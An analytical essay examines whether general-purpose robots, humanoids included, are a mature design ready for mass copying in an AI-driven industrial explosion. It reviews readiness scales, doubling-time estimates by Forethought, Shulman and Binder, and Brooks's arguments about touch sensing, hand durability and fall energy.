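# Are general-purpose robots a finished design that AI could simply copy?

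## What it takes for a robot design to be ready to copy

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different manual tasks in many places, whereas the robots that weld cars and stack boxes today each repeat one programmed job in one spot. Companies in China, the United States and Europe are now building general-purpose robots. The most visible are humanoids, which have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms, two hands and two legs. People who study the economics of AI are interested in general-purpose robots not only because they might save wages, but also because building robots is manual work, so robots that could do all manual work could build more robots.

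An industrial explosion might follow, meaning very fast growth of physical output in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, divides it into three stages. At first, AI directs human workers and gets more out of them. Then robots and other machines under AI control replace the workers, so machines can build more machines without human labour. The last stage is nanotechnology, with very small machines that multiply faster because they take less time to build. The machines reproduce as a group spread over many factories, with some making parts for the machines that make other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself at any stage. Forethought estimates that the first doubling of the robot stock would take about a year, assuming abundant AI labour and today's physical technology.

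The estimate depends heavily on that last assumption. One of the two calculations behind it begins with humanoids that "drop from the sky", already able to do every physical task a person can do. Forethought calls this scenario unrealistic and gives it less weight, but it shows what the forecast assumes. If such a machine exists, or nearly exists, growth is a matter of copying it, which takes materials, factories and time. Otherwise, a person or an AI has to invent it first, which also takes trials. Some of those will fail, and nobody can say beforehand how many.

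### The parts of a general-purpose robot

An actuator, which combines a motor, gearing and sensors, moves each joint of a robot. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer, a set of precision gears, trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI. The three main types are planetary gearboxes for weight-bearing joints, such as the thigh; cycloidal reducers, common in elbows; and strain wave gears, compact enough for wrists and fingers. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and torque sensors measure the force on it. Many designs also use precision screws, which turn rotation into a straight push.

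The hand is harder. A human hand has roughly 20 to 27 degrees of freedom (independent ways it can move), according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. Most robot hands effectively have far fewer, because their joints cannot move separately. It is not settled how much this matters. Denain and Rivière point out that Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers, so better software may make up for a worse hand in at least some jobs.

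Cameras provide the robot's vision and are cheap and plentiful. Tactile sensing, the measurement of touch, pressure and slip at the hand, is much less developed, and McKinsey lists better sensing skins among the things humanoids still need. Batteries are also weak, as most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while a working shift lasts eight to twelve. In newer machines, the model that controls this hardware is often a robot foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to turn camera images and instructions into movement.

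A general-purpose robot does not need legs. A mobile manipulator carries one or more arms on a wheeled or legged base, and a wheeled base avoids most of the difficulty of balancing.

An industrial arm also has motors, reducers and encoders, but it can do without most of the rest. The industry's trade body, the IFR, repeats the formal definition in *Industrial Robots*, which describes an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". "Multipurpose" here means that an engineer can program the arm to weld or to paint, not that the arm can work out a new task for itself. The arm draws its power from the building. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) describes how it has traditionally stood inside a cage that keeps people out. Engineers also arrange the workplace so that each part arrives at the position set in the program. A general-purpose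 robot has none of this help, so it has to carry its own energy, find the object and avoid the people in its way.

### Five tests of a mature design

A mature design is one that does its job reliably, at a known cost, from a production process that works at volume, so that others can build it without inventing anything. That breaks down into five tests:

1. It does the work, in the places where people would use it.
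2. It lasts a known number of hours.
3. Its cost at volume is known.
4. A production process yields good units, one after another.
5. Makers have converged on a common layout.

Engineers already have a scale for the first of these. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* recounts that Stan Sadin, a researcher at the agency, conceived the technology readiness levels in 1974, and that the version now in general use has nine. At level 1, a scientific finding is starting to be turned into an idea for a machine. At level 7, a prototype works in its real operating environment, and at level 9, the finished system has worked successfully in actual use. A robot that folds shirts in its maker's laboratory is somewhere in the middle of the scale, no matter how well it folds them.

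A major improvement to a level 9 technology goes back to level 1 on the scale, while the old version keeps its rating. A new kind of robot hand would therefore be unproven even on a proven arm. Moving up the scale is also slow. The chevron, a saw-toothed edge on a jet engine's nozzle that reduces noise, took about seven years to get from basic concept to commercial aircraft, a rise that NASA manager Fay Collier called "almost meteoric". Seven years is not a forecast for robots, because airliners face stricter approval than warehouse machines do. But a humanoid, with its dozens of moving joints, is also more complex than a chevron, which is a shaped piece of metal.

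Engineers usually measure how long a machine lasts by its mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of operating hours between breakdowns. Knowing the MTBF matters more than having a high one, because a factory manager who knows that a joint fails every 5,000 hours can stock spare joints and plan around the stops. In an industrial explosion, MTBF would also limit growth directly, since robots that wear out before doing the work needed to make their replacements do not multiply.

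Production and cost are rated on a separate scale, the manufacturing readiness levels, from 1 to 10. The US Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* place a product at level 8 when a pilot line has proved the manufacturing process and the detailed design is stable. At level 9, the maker has produced it at a low rate, met the cost targets for that stage and used actual data to work out how cost falls with experience. At level 10, the maker produces it at full rate and at the planned unit cost. By this standard, a price estimated from a prototype and a parts list is still a forecast.

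A machine that works may still be hard to manufacture, and this has been expensive for the American military. *Best Practices* (2010), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found billions of dollars of cost growth as weapon programmes moved from development to production, and further rises in unit cost after production had begun. The programmes had entered production with unsolved manufacturing problems. GAO also visited makers of jet engines, medical scanners, avionics and rail cars. These firms would not start production until their critical processes were in control, meaning repeatable and consistently producing parts within quality standards. GAO chose firms that had won awards for quality, and four of the weapon programmes it examined closely had known problems, so the comparison exaggerates the usual gap, but it is still good evidence that the gap exists.

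The idea of convergence comes from the study of industries rather than from engineering. William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the concept of a dominant design in the 1970s from the history of the car industry. A later chapter by Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, describes three phases. In the fluid phase, a new product is often "crude, expensive, and unreliable", and makers compete on what it can do. They build it in small plants with general-purpose tools and skilled workers because the design keeps changing. In the transitional phase, at least one design becomes stable enough to make in quantity. Then a dominant design emerges, competition shifts to price, and the industry enters the specific phase, with large plants that use special-purpose automatic machinery. By then, even a small change to the product is costly because it can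 force changes all along the production line.

An industrial explosion, in which robots build robots, requires highly automated factories. These should come last in this sequence, because a company that tools up such a factory while the design is still changing may have to scrap the tooling at the next redesign.

A dominant design need not be the best one possible. Abernathy and Utterback's example, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), is the Douglas DC-3 airliner. Commercial aircraft saw no major innovation between the DC-3's introduction in 1936 and the jets of the 1950s, yet refinements to the same concept cut airlines' operating cost per passenger-mile by another 50 percent. A robot design could likewise be ready to copy and still have much room for improvement.

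Researchers disagree about when a design counts as dominant. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) reviews the rival definitions. The most exact, from Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman, requires one configuration, or a narrow range of them, to take over 50 percent of new sales and hold that share for at least four years, so nobody can identify a dominant design until years after it takes the lead. Researchers find dominant designs in parts as well as in whole products. In cars, for example, the petrol engine had beaten steam and electricity by 1902, decades before the V-8 became the standard petrol engine. Robot makers might likewise settle on an actuator long before they settle on a hand or on legs.

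Of the five tests, convergence is the weakest evidence. Some of the scholars in Murmann and Frenken's review think that a dominant design wins because it is the best compromise. Others think that an early lead in sales, which may be luck, lowers the winner's costs until rivals cannot catch up. Convergence can also be temporary. One study in the review found that aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, after which variety grew again as aircraft took on more uses. (In the DC-3 story, the stable period runs from 1936 into the 1950s, so the dates depend heavily on the definition.) Nor does copying require convergence. If one firm were producing a robot that worked and lasted, at a known cost, that robot could be copied even if no rival's machine looked like it. Convergence is useful as a sign that the trials are mostly over. Murmann and Frenken write that when a product is new,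 makers learn what it can do and what users want only by trying different designs, and only one or a few of those designs succeed. While companies are still trying different layouts, most of them have probably chosen one that will fail.

### The industrial arm against the tests

One kind of robot, the industrial arm, passes all five tests. It plainly does its work, since factories had a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

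Its working life is known too, although the figures from makers and from factories differ. Robot makers told Sanneman and colleagues that they set minimum targets of around 16,000 hours of operation and that some products last 80,000. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, reports claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. Maintenance records are less flattering. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* used seven years of failure data from a car plant and found that the chance of a robot running 10,000 hours without a failure varied from 15 to 62 percent. The study assumed a constant failure rate, under which the chance of surviving *t* hours is

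R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF)

and its percentages therefore correspond to an MTBF of between about 5,300 and 21,000 hours. Even the best of these is about half the lowest of the makers' claims in Sickler's list. That is one plant, and paint shops may be hard on robots. But the arm passes the test because a plant can measure such numbers and plan by them.

Sickler reports that a robot cell, meaning the arm together with its conveyors, sensors and tools, stops every 87 minutes on average, and that about 80 percent of stops have a cause outside the robot. Sickler ran a company that sold monitoring software for such cells, and so had a reason to emphasize the problem. Still, most of the stops with outside causes take less than 12 minutes to fix, and the fixes are varied manual work of the sort an arm cannot do, so a mature arm has never been enough to make a factory run itself.

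IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the market for industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion, and IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) counts 542,000 installations in 2024. These figures give a rough average price of $31,000 per robot, across small arms and very large ones.

The evidence on production is less direct, since makers do not publish what share of their arms fail inspection. But they have built arms in large numbers since the 1990s, and Denain and Rivière call them the "oldest and most mature category" of robot. The layout also changes slowly. One large maker told Sanneman and colleagues that an arm's innovation cycle lasts about seven years, and they found that recent innovation was mostly in safety systems and added sensors, with little change to the arm itself. This fits Utterback's description of the specific phase.

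Other machines pass some of the tests and fail others. The troubled weapons that GAO studied had designs good enough for the military to order, but they failed on cost and production. By contrast, McKinsey describes humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree that sell for under $10,000 but can carry almost nothing, so they are suited to research and demonstrations. Their usefulness in a factory is still unproven. The arm's record also does not carry over to a general-purpose robot that uses the same motors and reducers, because those parts were proven in a machine that stands still in a cage, plugged into the wall.

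## The case that existing technology is enough

People who think existing technology is enough point out that an industrial arm cannot see or think. They argue that robot bodies have been good enough for decades and have lacked only a competent controller, which an AI that could do human cognitive work would provide.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2023, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Patel asked whether existing robots were dexterous enough for most physical work. Shulman answered that there were also very few of them. Robot makers sold hundreds of thousands of machines a year for tens of billions of dollars, while carmakers sold over 60 million cars for more than $2 trillion. Hands were probably the scarcest part. Shulman said companies knew how to make them but made very few, partly because nobody had the software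 to use them. He added that wheels could often replace legs.

Shulman estimated that car factories could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they switched to robots and produced the same total weight. Sixty million cars of 1.5 tonnes each do weigh as much as a billion robots of 90 kilograms each. But Shulman granted that a good robot costs more per kilogram than a car, and the precedent he cited, the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, took several years.

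A company that builds a second factory today also has to find people to run it, and since the number of people hardly grows, each extra factory is worth less than the one before. In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman argued that capable robots would remove this limit, because investors could then pay for more workers just as they pay for more machines. Output would grow as fast as the whole system of factories, robots and power plants could copy itself. He said that "the lack of smart, efficient robot controllers" had held robotics back.

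Shulman also told 80,000 Hours that animals prove strong, dexterous bodies are physically possible, and that robots have been improving for decades. A sceptic would therefore have to argue that robot and solar panel manufacturing is already close to its limits. Even then, Shulman thought the doubling time might stretch only to two or four years.

Animals show that a dexterous body is possible, which is a good answer to anyone who says that capable robots can never exist. They are less useful for predicting when such robots will exist, because they do not show engineers how to build one. Shulman also did not assume that technology would stay fixed. The estimate he gave Patel allowed for incremental improvements designed by AI, and he thought that future robot hands might use "quite different technology" from today's.

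### Two estimates of a one-year doubling

Forethought's figure of about a year, in the note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, comes from two rough calculations. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new machinery a year, it can match its own value in a year, and if it makes half as much it needs two. For US manufacturing in 2022, Forethought puts value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) at $2.6 billion and physical capital at $5.4 billion. Both figures must be trillions. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, counts about $27 trillion of private plant across the whole US economy in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The slip does not affect the ratio:

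5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

That is how long a fixed set of factories would take to produce its own value. If every new machine immediately went to work making more machines, the stock would grow at a continuous rate of 48 percent a year and double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock also wore out each year, it would double in 1.8 years. Two years is therefore a reasonable estimate from these figures.

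Forethought makes several adjustments to get from two years to one. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but ambitious companies have built them faster, so Forethought makes only a small correction for this. The ratio also leaves out the cost of labour, which Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh. The main adjustment is a two- to fourfold gain in productivity from having very capable AI in charge. Forethought bases this on differences among people and firms today: the best manual workers produce perhaps twice the average, and the best firms perhaps three times. Together these would give a sixfold gain, which Forethought reduces to that range because new factories are hard to build quickly. Better planning could provide some of the gain without any new machine, but the rest requires robots as good as the best manual workers.

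The calculation in which humanoids drop from the sky starts from wages instead. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would work three times the hours, and Forethought assumes that good AI direction would make it twice as productive per hour as the average person. It would then earn $240,000 a year and recoup its $100,000 price in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes almost the same calculation, with the same price but a robot that works five times an employee's hours, and gets six months.

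Five months is too short, because the price of a robot includes only a small slice of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the robot stock is to double every year, its owners need new factories every year and cannot wait ten years for the money. Forethought's correction multiplies the factory part of the robot's cost by 10/T, where T is the doubling time in years. If f is the share of the price that now pays for factories and their equipment, a robot covers the cost of its successor when

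240,000 × T ≥ 100,000 × (1 − f + 10f/T)

With a doubling time of two years, the robot earns $480,000, which is enough for almost any value of f. With a doubling time of one year, its earnings are enough only if f is below about 16 percent.

Forethought also expects building factories in weeks to be much more expensive, which brings its estimate to one to two years. It then halves this, assuming that human cognitive labour makes up half of a robot's cost and that AI would supply it almost for free. The result is again about a year or less.

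The appendix closes with a less confident estimate of "on the order of a few years" for the first doublings. The precedents it cites (solar panels, smartphones and electric cars) doubled about every two years. Shulman had made the same tenfold correction for factories in the interview with Patel. He still expected a doubling time of less than a year, because he thought mass production, AI engineering and the end of human wages would cut other costs by at least as much.

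### Binder's input-output calculation

A lathe factory can help to build another factory like itself, but a biscuit factory can't. Forethought's ratio combines the two kinds, while *The AI Industrial Explosion* separates them using US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

The tables cover 398 sectors in 2017 and show, for example, how many dollars of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. Binder adds the machinery and buildings each sector needs per dollar of yearly output, and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and buildings 2 to 4 percent. He also adds roads, water systems and public power utilities, since private industry could not run without them.

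Suppose now that nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade. All output then becomes material for other products, replaces worn-out capital or adds to the capital stock:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt)

Here x is the list of every sector's yearly output. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials used, D the replacements for worn-out capital and B the capital that has to be in place. If every sector grows at the same rate g, the equation becomes

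gBx = (I − A − D)x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest rate at which such an economy can grow, now known as the von Neumann growth rate. Only one mix of industries can sustain it.

With a single sector, the formula simplifies to g = (1 − a − d)/b. If a sector uses 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements per dollar of output, and needs a dollar of capital to produce it, it has 40 cents left to expand with. It therefore grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in 1.7 years (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by 0.4). The full calculation covers all 398 sectors together and, with free labour, gives a rate of 0.61 a year and a doubling time of 1.1 years.

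Labour would not be free, because someone has to build the robots and the computers that run them. Binder therefore adds two sectors, robots and compute. For each dollar a sector used to spend per year on physical labour, it must own about 10 cents' worth of robots. This figure is based on a $30,000 robot doing the work of four full-time employees paid $70,000 a year each. Every job, whether in an office or a factory, also needs computing power. One server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, provides enough to replace 130 workers.

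The tables contain no robot industry of the kind Binder needs, so he puts together its list of inputs from related industries: 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. He uses the figures for a car plant for the robot factory itself.

The doubling times, in years, depend on how intensively existing plants operate:

| Use of existing plants | Free labour | $30,000 robot | Robot and compute costs ten times higher |
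|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full capacity within present shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Making robots and computing ten times as expensive less than doubles the time this economy takes to double in size, because they are a small part of what it has to produce. Most of the effort of copying an industrial economy goes into buildings, machine tools and metal. On the fastest-growing path, robots account for 1.4 percent of output and data centres for 0.5 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for construction and 17.1 percent for machinery.

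The computing cost is the less certain of the two. It depends on how much computation is needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase does not cover the worst case.

The rates in the table also assume that owners reinvest everything and that new factories start operating as soon as they are paid for. Binder relaxes both assumptions. If plants run round the clock, more expensive mining, a move away from fossil fuels and construction delays raise the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.2 years. An illustrative allowance for consumption raises it to 2.2 years. The result is not specific to American industry. In a coarser version with free labour, the average doubling time across 16 rich countries was 1.3 years, and Germany's was the longest at 1.8 years.

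Binder's case for cheap robots also includes a simple payback sum. If a robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, and works every hour of the year, then

$30 × 8,760 hours = $262,800 a year

$30,000 ÷ $262,800 ≈ 0.11 years, or about six weeks

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports the price by comparing the robot's parts to those of a car. He also cites Unitree's child-sized G1, at about $13,500, and Tesla's reported target of $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. The earlier post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* says humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which it attributes to small production runs and custom engineering.

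The payback calculation gives the minimum time a robot has to last. A $30,000 robot earns back its price after 1,000 hours of work. A $300,000 robot needs 10,000 hours, not far below the 16,000 that makers of industrial arms set as their minimum target. A cheap robot could therefore be fairly fragile and still pay for itself, but one at today's prices would need to be nearly as durable as an industrial arm.

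### Where the calculations assume a working robot

All of the payback calculations combine a price based on robots that companies sell or plan to sell with the earnings of a human worker, so they hold only if a robot at that price can do a person's work. Forethought states this assumption openly. In Binder's model it is less obvious, because it is part of the figure of four workers per robot. A year has a little over four times as many hours as an employee works, so even if the robot ran nonstop, it would have to get about as much done in an hour as a person does, in every physical job in mining, construction and manufacturing.

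Binder writes that current humanoids may lack dexterity and intelligence, but that these problems would be "straightforwardly solvable given advanced artificial intelligence". He summarizes his results as including no technological improvement "beyond that required to automate human labor". So his calculation uses existing technology for steel mills, lathes and power stations, but makes an exception for the general-purpose robot. The size of that exception depends on how much development the robot still needs.

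The growth rate depends mostly on whether robots can do the work and little on what they cost, so slowness would not matter much. If robots worked at a tenth of human speed, each job would need ten of them and about ten times the computing. This is Binder's expensive case, and the economy would still double in about two years. But if a robot could not thread a cable through a housing at any speed, a factory could not solve the problem by buying ten of them, and no price in the model would account for it.

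Binder argues that if robots could do all but one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That is a little over four doublings. By the same rule, robots that could do three quarters of the work would allow two doublings, and robots that could do half would allow one.

This is a strength of the position, because a good but imperfect robot could still start very fast growth. However, the rule assumes that the freed workers can do whatever tasks are left. It also only postpones the design problem. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold. They may well have, but the input-output tables cannot support that engineering forecast.

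"Hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation," Binder writes. He points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job should also be able to run a machine, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering would require it to master spatial reasoning and real-time control. He also notes that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. AI systems, he adds, already fold laundry and assemble boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

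The split hook is good evidence that many jobs need a less capable hand than one might think. It is weaker evidence about robots, because a person with a hook still has the rest of a human body, often including another hand. The AI systems are more direct evidence, but folding laundry doesn't show that a robot could do the whole range of work in a steel mill or on a building site.

Binder also argues that production needs dexterity only because engineers designed it around people with hands. Machines with tools mounted on their arms would not need to grip them. This is plausible, but it does not fit well with the growth calculation, which uses the production methods of 2017, where people with hands do whatever the machines cannot. Binder expects redesigned methods to make growth even faster. But someone would first have to design, build and test them across hundreds of industries, and the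 one-year figure includes no time for that.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". Predicting fast growth also depends on a claim about technology. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post introducing a podcast interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair description of the input-output work, which strongly supports the view that the rest of the economy could grow quickly enough to use capable robots if they existed, but doesn't establish how soon they will exist.

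### Starting from almost no robots

Even with a working robot, output would not double in the first year. The one-year doubling time applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and the present US economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift from the present mix to the right one while holding consumption at its present level.

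He measures progress by the output of utilities, because every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. Utility output takes 4.3 years to double if plants run as much as they do now, and 2.4 years if they run round the clock. Machinery and metal production double within months. If construction delays average about half a year and owners reinvest half of output, the first doubling of energy takes 4.3 years even if plants run round the clock, and the second takes another 2.3 years.

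The number of robots grows from near zero to about 20 million in roughly four years. With plants running round the clock, it reaches the hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder's later essay also starts from today's economy, which has few autonomous robots and a short supply of the machine tools for making more. He expects overall production to take several years to double.

A simpler model in the same post shows how much the size of the initial investment matters. Suppose that investors put a share s of the existing economy's output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate g. If v is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, the automated sector matches the old economy after

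t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s) years

The investment share s has a weak effect because it is inside a logarithm. Binder finds that investing 13 percent of GDP, about what the US now puts into physical capital, doubles output in about five years, while investing 0.1 percent doubles it in about twelve. An industrial explosion could therefore begin with little money and few robots.

Both models' estimates, however, start from the point when robots can already replace human workers, so they leave out the time spent inventing the robot. Binder notes that the detailed model assumes "a mature automated economy from the start", and that slow early investment or longer construction times would add to its estimates, although industry may have moved towards automation by then, which would shorten them. A much smaller initial investment adds only a few years, but if a working design takes another five years,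 every date in the forecast moves back by five years.

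## The case that today's robot bodies fall short, and the reply from remote control

Binder's growth model starts on the day a robot can replace a worker, so its dates depend on whether that robot needs a new body or only a better controller. In a September 2025 post, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids lack the sense of touch that manual work requires, and that their makers have no good way to teach it. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, because he now sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they have no legs. But he has also worked with robot grippers since the 1970s, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot.

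### What a hand can feel

Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, gives up on one that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light another. She can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense force through her muscles.

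The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. The four types differ in how quickly they adapt to steady pressure and how large an area each covers. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and tension.

Brooks also argues that nobody yet knows how to record, transmit or replay touch. Neural networks learned speech, images and language from recordings, and in each case engineers had already worked out which parts of the signal to keep. Telephone engineers, for example, had learned how to compress a voice so that a distant listener could still understand it. There is no such tradition for touch. Brooks reports that Tesla and Figure, two American humanoid makers, planned to train their robots on video of people at work, which shows where the fingers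 go but not how hard they press.

A good part of Brooks's argument concerns the robot's controller. Missing sensors are a fault in the body, but missing recordings are a fault in the training, which a better method might fix without changing the body. When a reader asked whether a slow robot could still be useful, Brooks replied that speed was not his point, and that robots trained by "the current approaches" would not learn the tasks at all.

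The match experiment can also be read more hopefully, since the woman with numb fingertips did light the match. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is far below what factory work or nursing requires. He added that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognize the objects inside and pull out the right one. The bag is a stronger example than the match, because a robot's cameras cannot make up for missing touch when they cannot see the object. Mechanics also have to work by touch when they start a nut on the far side of a bracket.

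Robot hands have recently gained many more touch sensors. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an essay on whether AI could solve robotics, quotes the newsletter Construction Physics on two robot hands, one with 17 sensors and one from Unitree with 94. These numbers are out of date. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of more than 40 hands, lists one from PaXini with 1,140 sensing points and one from Xiaomi with 1,500, which is about 9 percent of the number in a human hand.

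A robot may not need all 17,000. In one experiment Pei describes, researchers cut the touch sensors on a robot hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93 percent of its performance. But they chose which sensors to remove with particular tasks in mind, and a general-purpose hand must handle tasks its designers did not foresee. Pei considers the variety of sensors a major obstacle. Some hands have pressure-sensitive skins, some have magnetic arrays, and some have tiny cameras that film a piece of soft rubber as it deforms. Data from one type is hard to reuse with another, which supports Brooks's point about recording.

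Even with good sensors, a robot has to control how hard it pushes. Engineers have known for over 40 years how to do this by programming an arm to behave as if it had a spring and a shock absorber attached. The method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the task and the surroundings, so it works in a factory cell but does not generalize. Newer robots mostly learn positions instead of forces. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*, 2026) that a robot can avoid the problem by moving slowly, as a driver could nudge a chair into place with a car. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves smoothly with empty hands but very slowly when holding car parts.

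### Strength, heat and wear

An average man can lift at least 40 kilograms off the ground, 20 in each hand, according to the Construction Physics passage. It gives 9 kilograms for NASA's Robonaut 2 hand and 4 for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a well-known research model (Ingenia's *Hands as machines* gives 5). These comparisons are also out of date, since Pei lists a hand from the Chinese company Linkerbot with a rated load of 30 kilograms. But a hand with a strong grip can still have weak fingers. One open-source hand in the survey can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, yet each fingertip presses with only 2.14 newtons on average, about the weight of a 220-gram object.

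Fingers are hard to make strong because small electric motors are weak for their weight. A motor gets its torque, or turning force, from current flowing through wire in a magnetic field. Suppose an engineer halves every dimension of a motor, and keeps the same magnets and the same current per unit area of wire. The wire then has a quarter of the cross-section, so it carries a quarter of the current. It is half as long, and it pushes at half the distance from the axis:

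1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16

The torque falls to a sixteenth while the weight falls only to an eighth. To get the old torque back, the engineer has to increase the current per unit area 16 times. Heat rises with the square of that figure and with the volume of wire:

16² × 1/8 = 32

The small motor therefore gives off 32 times as much heat as the large one for the same torque, and has a quarter of the surface area to lose it through. In the extreme case, according to Inference Magazine, the motor becomes a "heat machine".

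Gears avoid most of this, but they make forces harder to sense. With little gearing, the current in a motor is a good measure of the force at the joint, so the motor can also serve as a force sensor. Heavy gearing adds friction that hides small forces, and it makes the finger stiff when something pushes against it. The designer of a robot finger therefore has to choose between strength, low heat and sensitivity in a space a few millimetres wide.

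Experts disagree about whether this calls for a new kind of actuator. Inference Magazine argues that better control of current hardware would let robots do some useful tasks, but that doing all human tasks would require a major advance in hardware. Most of the roboticists who spoke to Quanta Magazine also wanted better touch sensors and hands that are powerful, light and somewhat flexible, but none thought that robots would need artificial muscles.

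Wear may be the more urgent problem. Pei concludes that durability under realistic loads, rather than the number of joints, now limits robot hands. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, and makers rate the leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. If those ratings held in real work, a hand would last one to two months. A hand from the company Wuji costs about $16,000 and is rated for just over 300,000 cycles. At the warehouse rate, replacing it would cost $13,000 to $16,000 a month. Round-the-clock labour would cost about $22,000 a month at the $30 an hour that Binder uses. A humanoid with two such hands, each working at the warehouse rate, would therefore cost more in replacement hands than it saved in wages.

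This calculation is rough. Pei warns that ratings cannot show when a hand will need replacing unless the maker states the load, and a plant could repair a hand instead of buying another. Heavier loads could also shorten a hand's life, since companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. Robot hands do not yet have a known working life in hours, as industrial arms do.

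Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Factories rely on suction cups and on a mid-1960s design called the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two straight fingers that open and close. The German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties of it. However, Pei describes simple jointed hands now used in industrial picking, though they have few independent joints and are poor at moving an object within the hand.

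### What happens when a large robot falls

A humanoid keeps its balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors. If it falls, the energy from those motors goes into flailing metal limbs. People feel safe beside half-size humanoids, but Brooks advises them to stay three metres away from a full-size one while it walks. If a designer doubles a robot's length, width and depth, its mass grows by a factor of 2³ = 8, and Brooks concludes that its energy does too.

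For a fall, this is too low. A falling robot releases the energy

E = mgh

where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the distance that its centre of mass drops. If every dimension grows by a factor s, the mass grows by s³ and the drop grows by s, so the energy grows by s⁴. A robot twice as tall therefore falls with 16 times the energy, which is double Brooks's figure. For a robot 50 percent taller, the increase is 5.1 times, where Brooks has about 3.4.

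For example, a robot that is 90 centimetres tall and weighs 10 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 44 joules when it falls flat. The same design at 1.8 metres weighs 80 kilograms and releases about 706 joules. If both topple like rigid poles, the small robot's head hits the floor at 5.1 metres per second and the large robot's at 7.3.

Brooks notes that a limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only as s² when a robot is scaled up by a factor of s. A larger robot therefore tends to need thicker legs, although designers can save weight with hollow limbs and do not have to enlarge the robot in exact proportion. Falls also damage the robot. If the energy of a fall grows as s⁴ and the robot's mass as s³, each kilogram of a robot twice as tall has to absorb twice as much energy.

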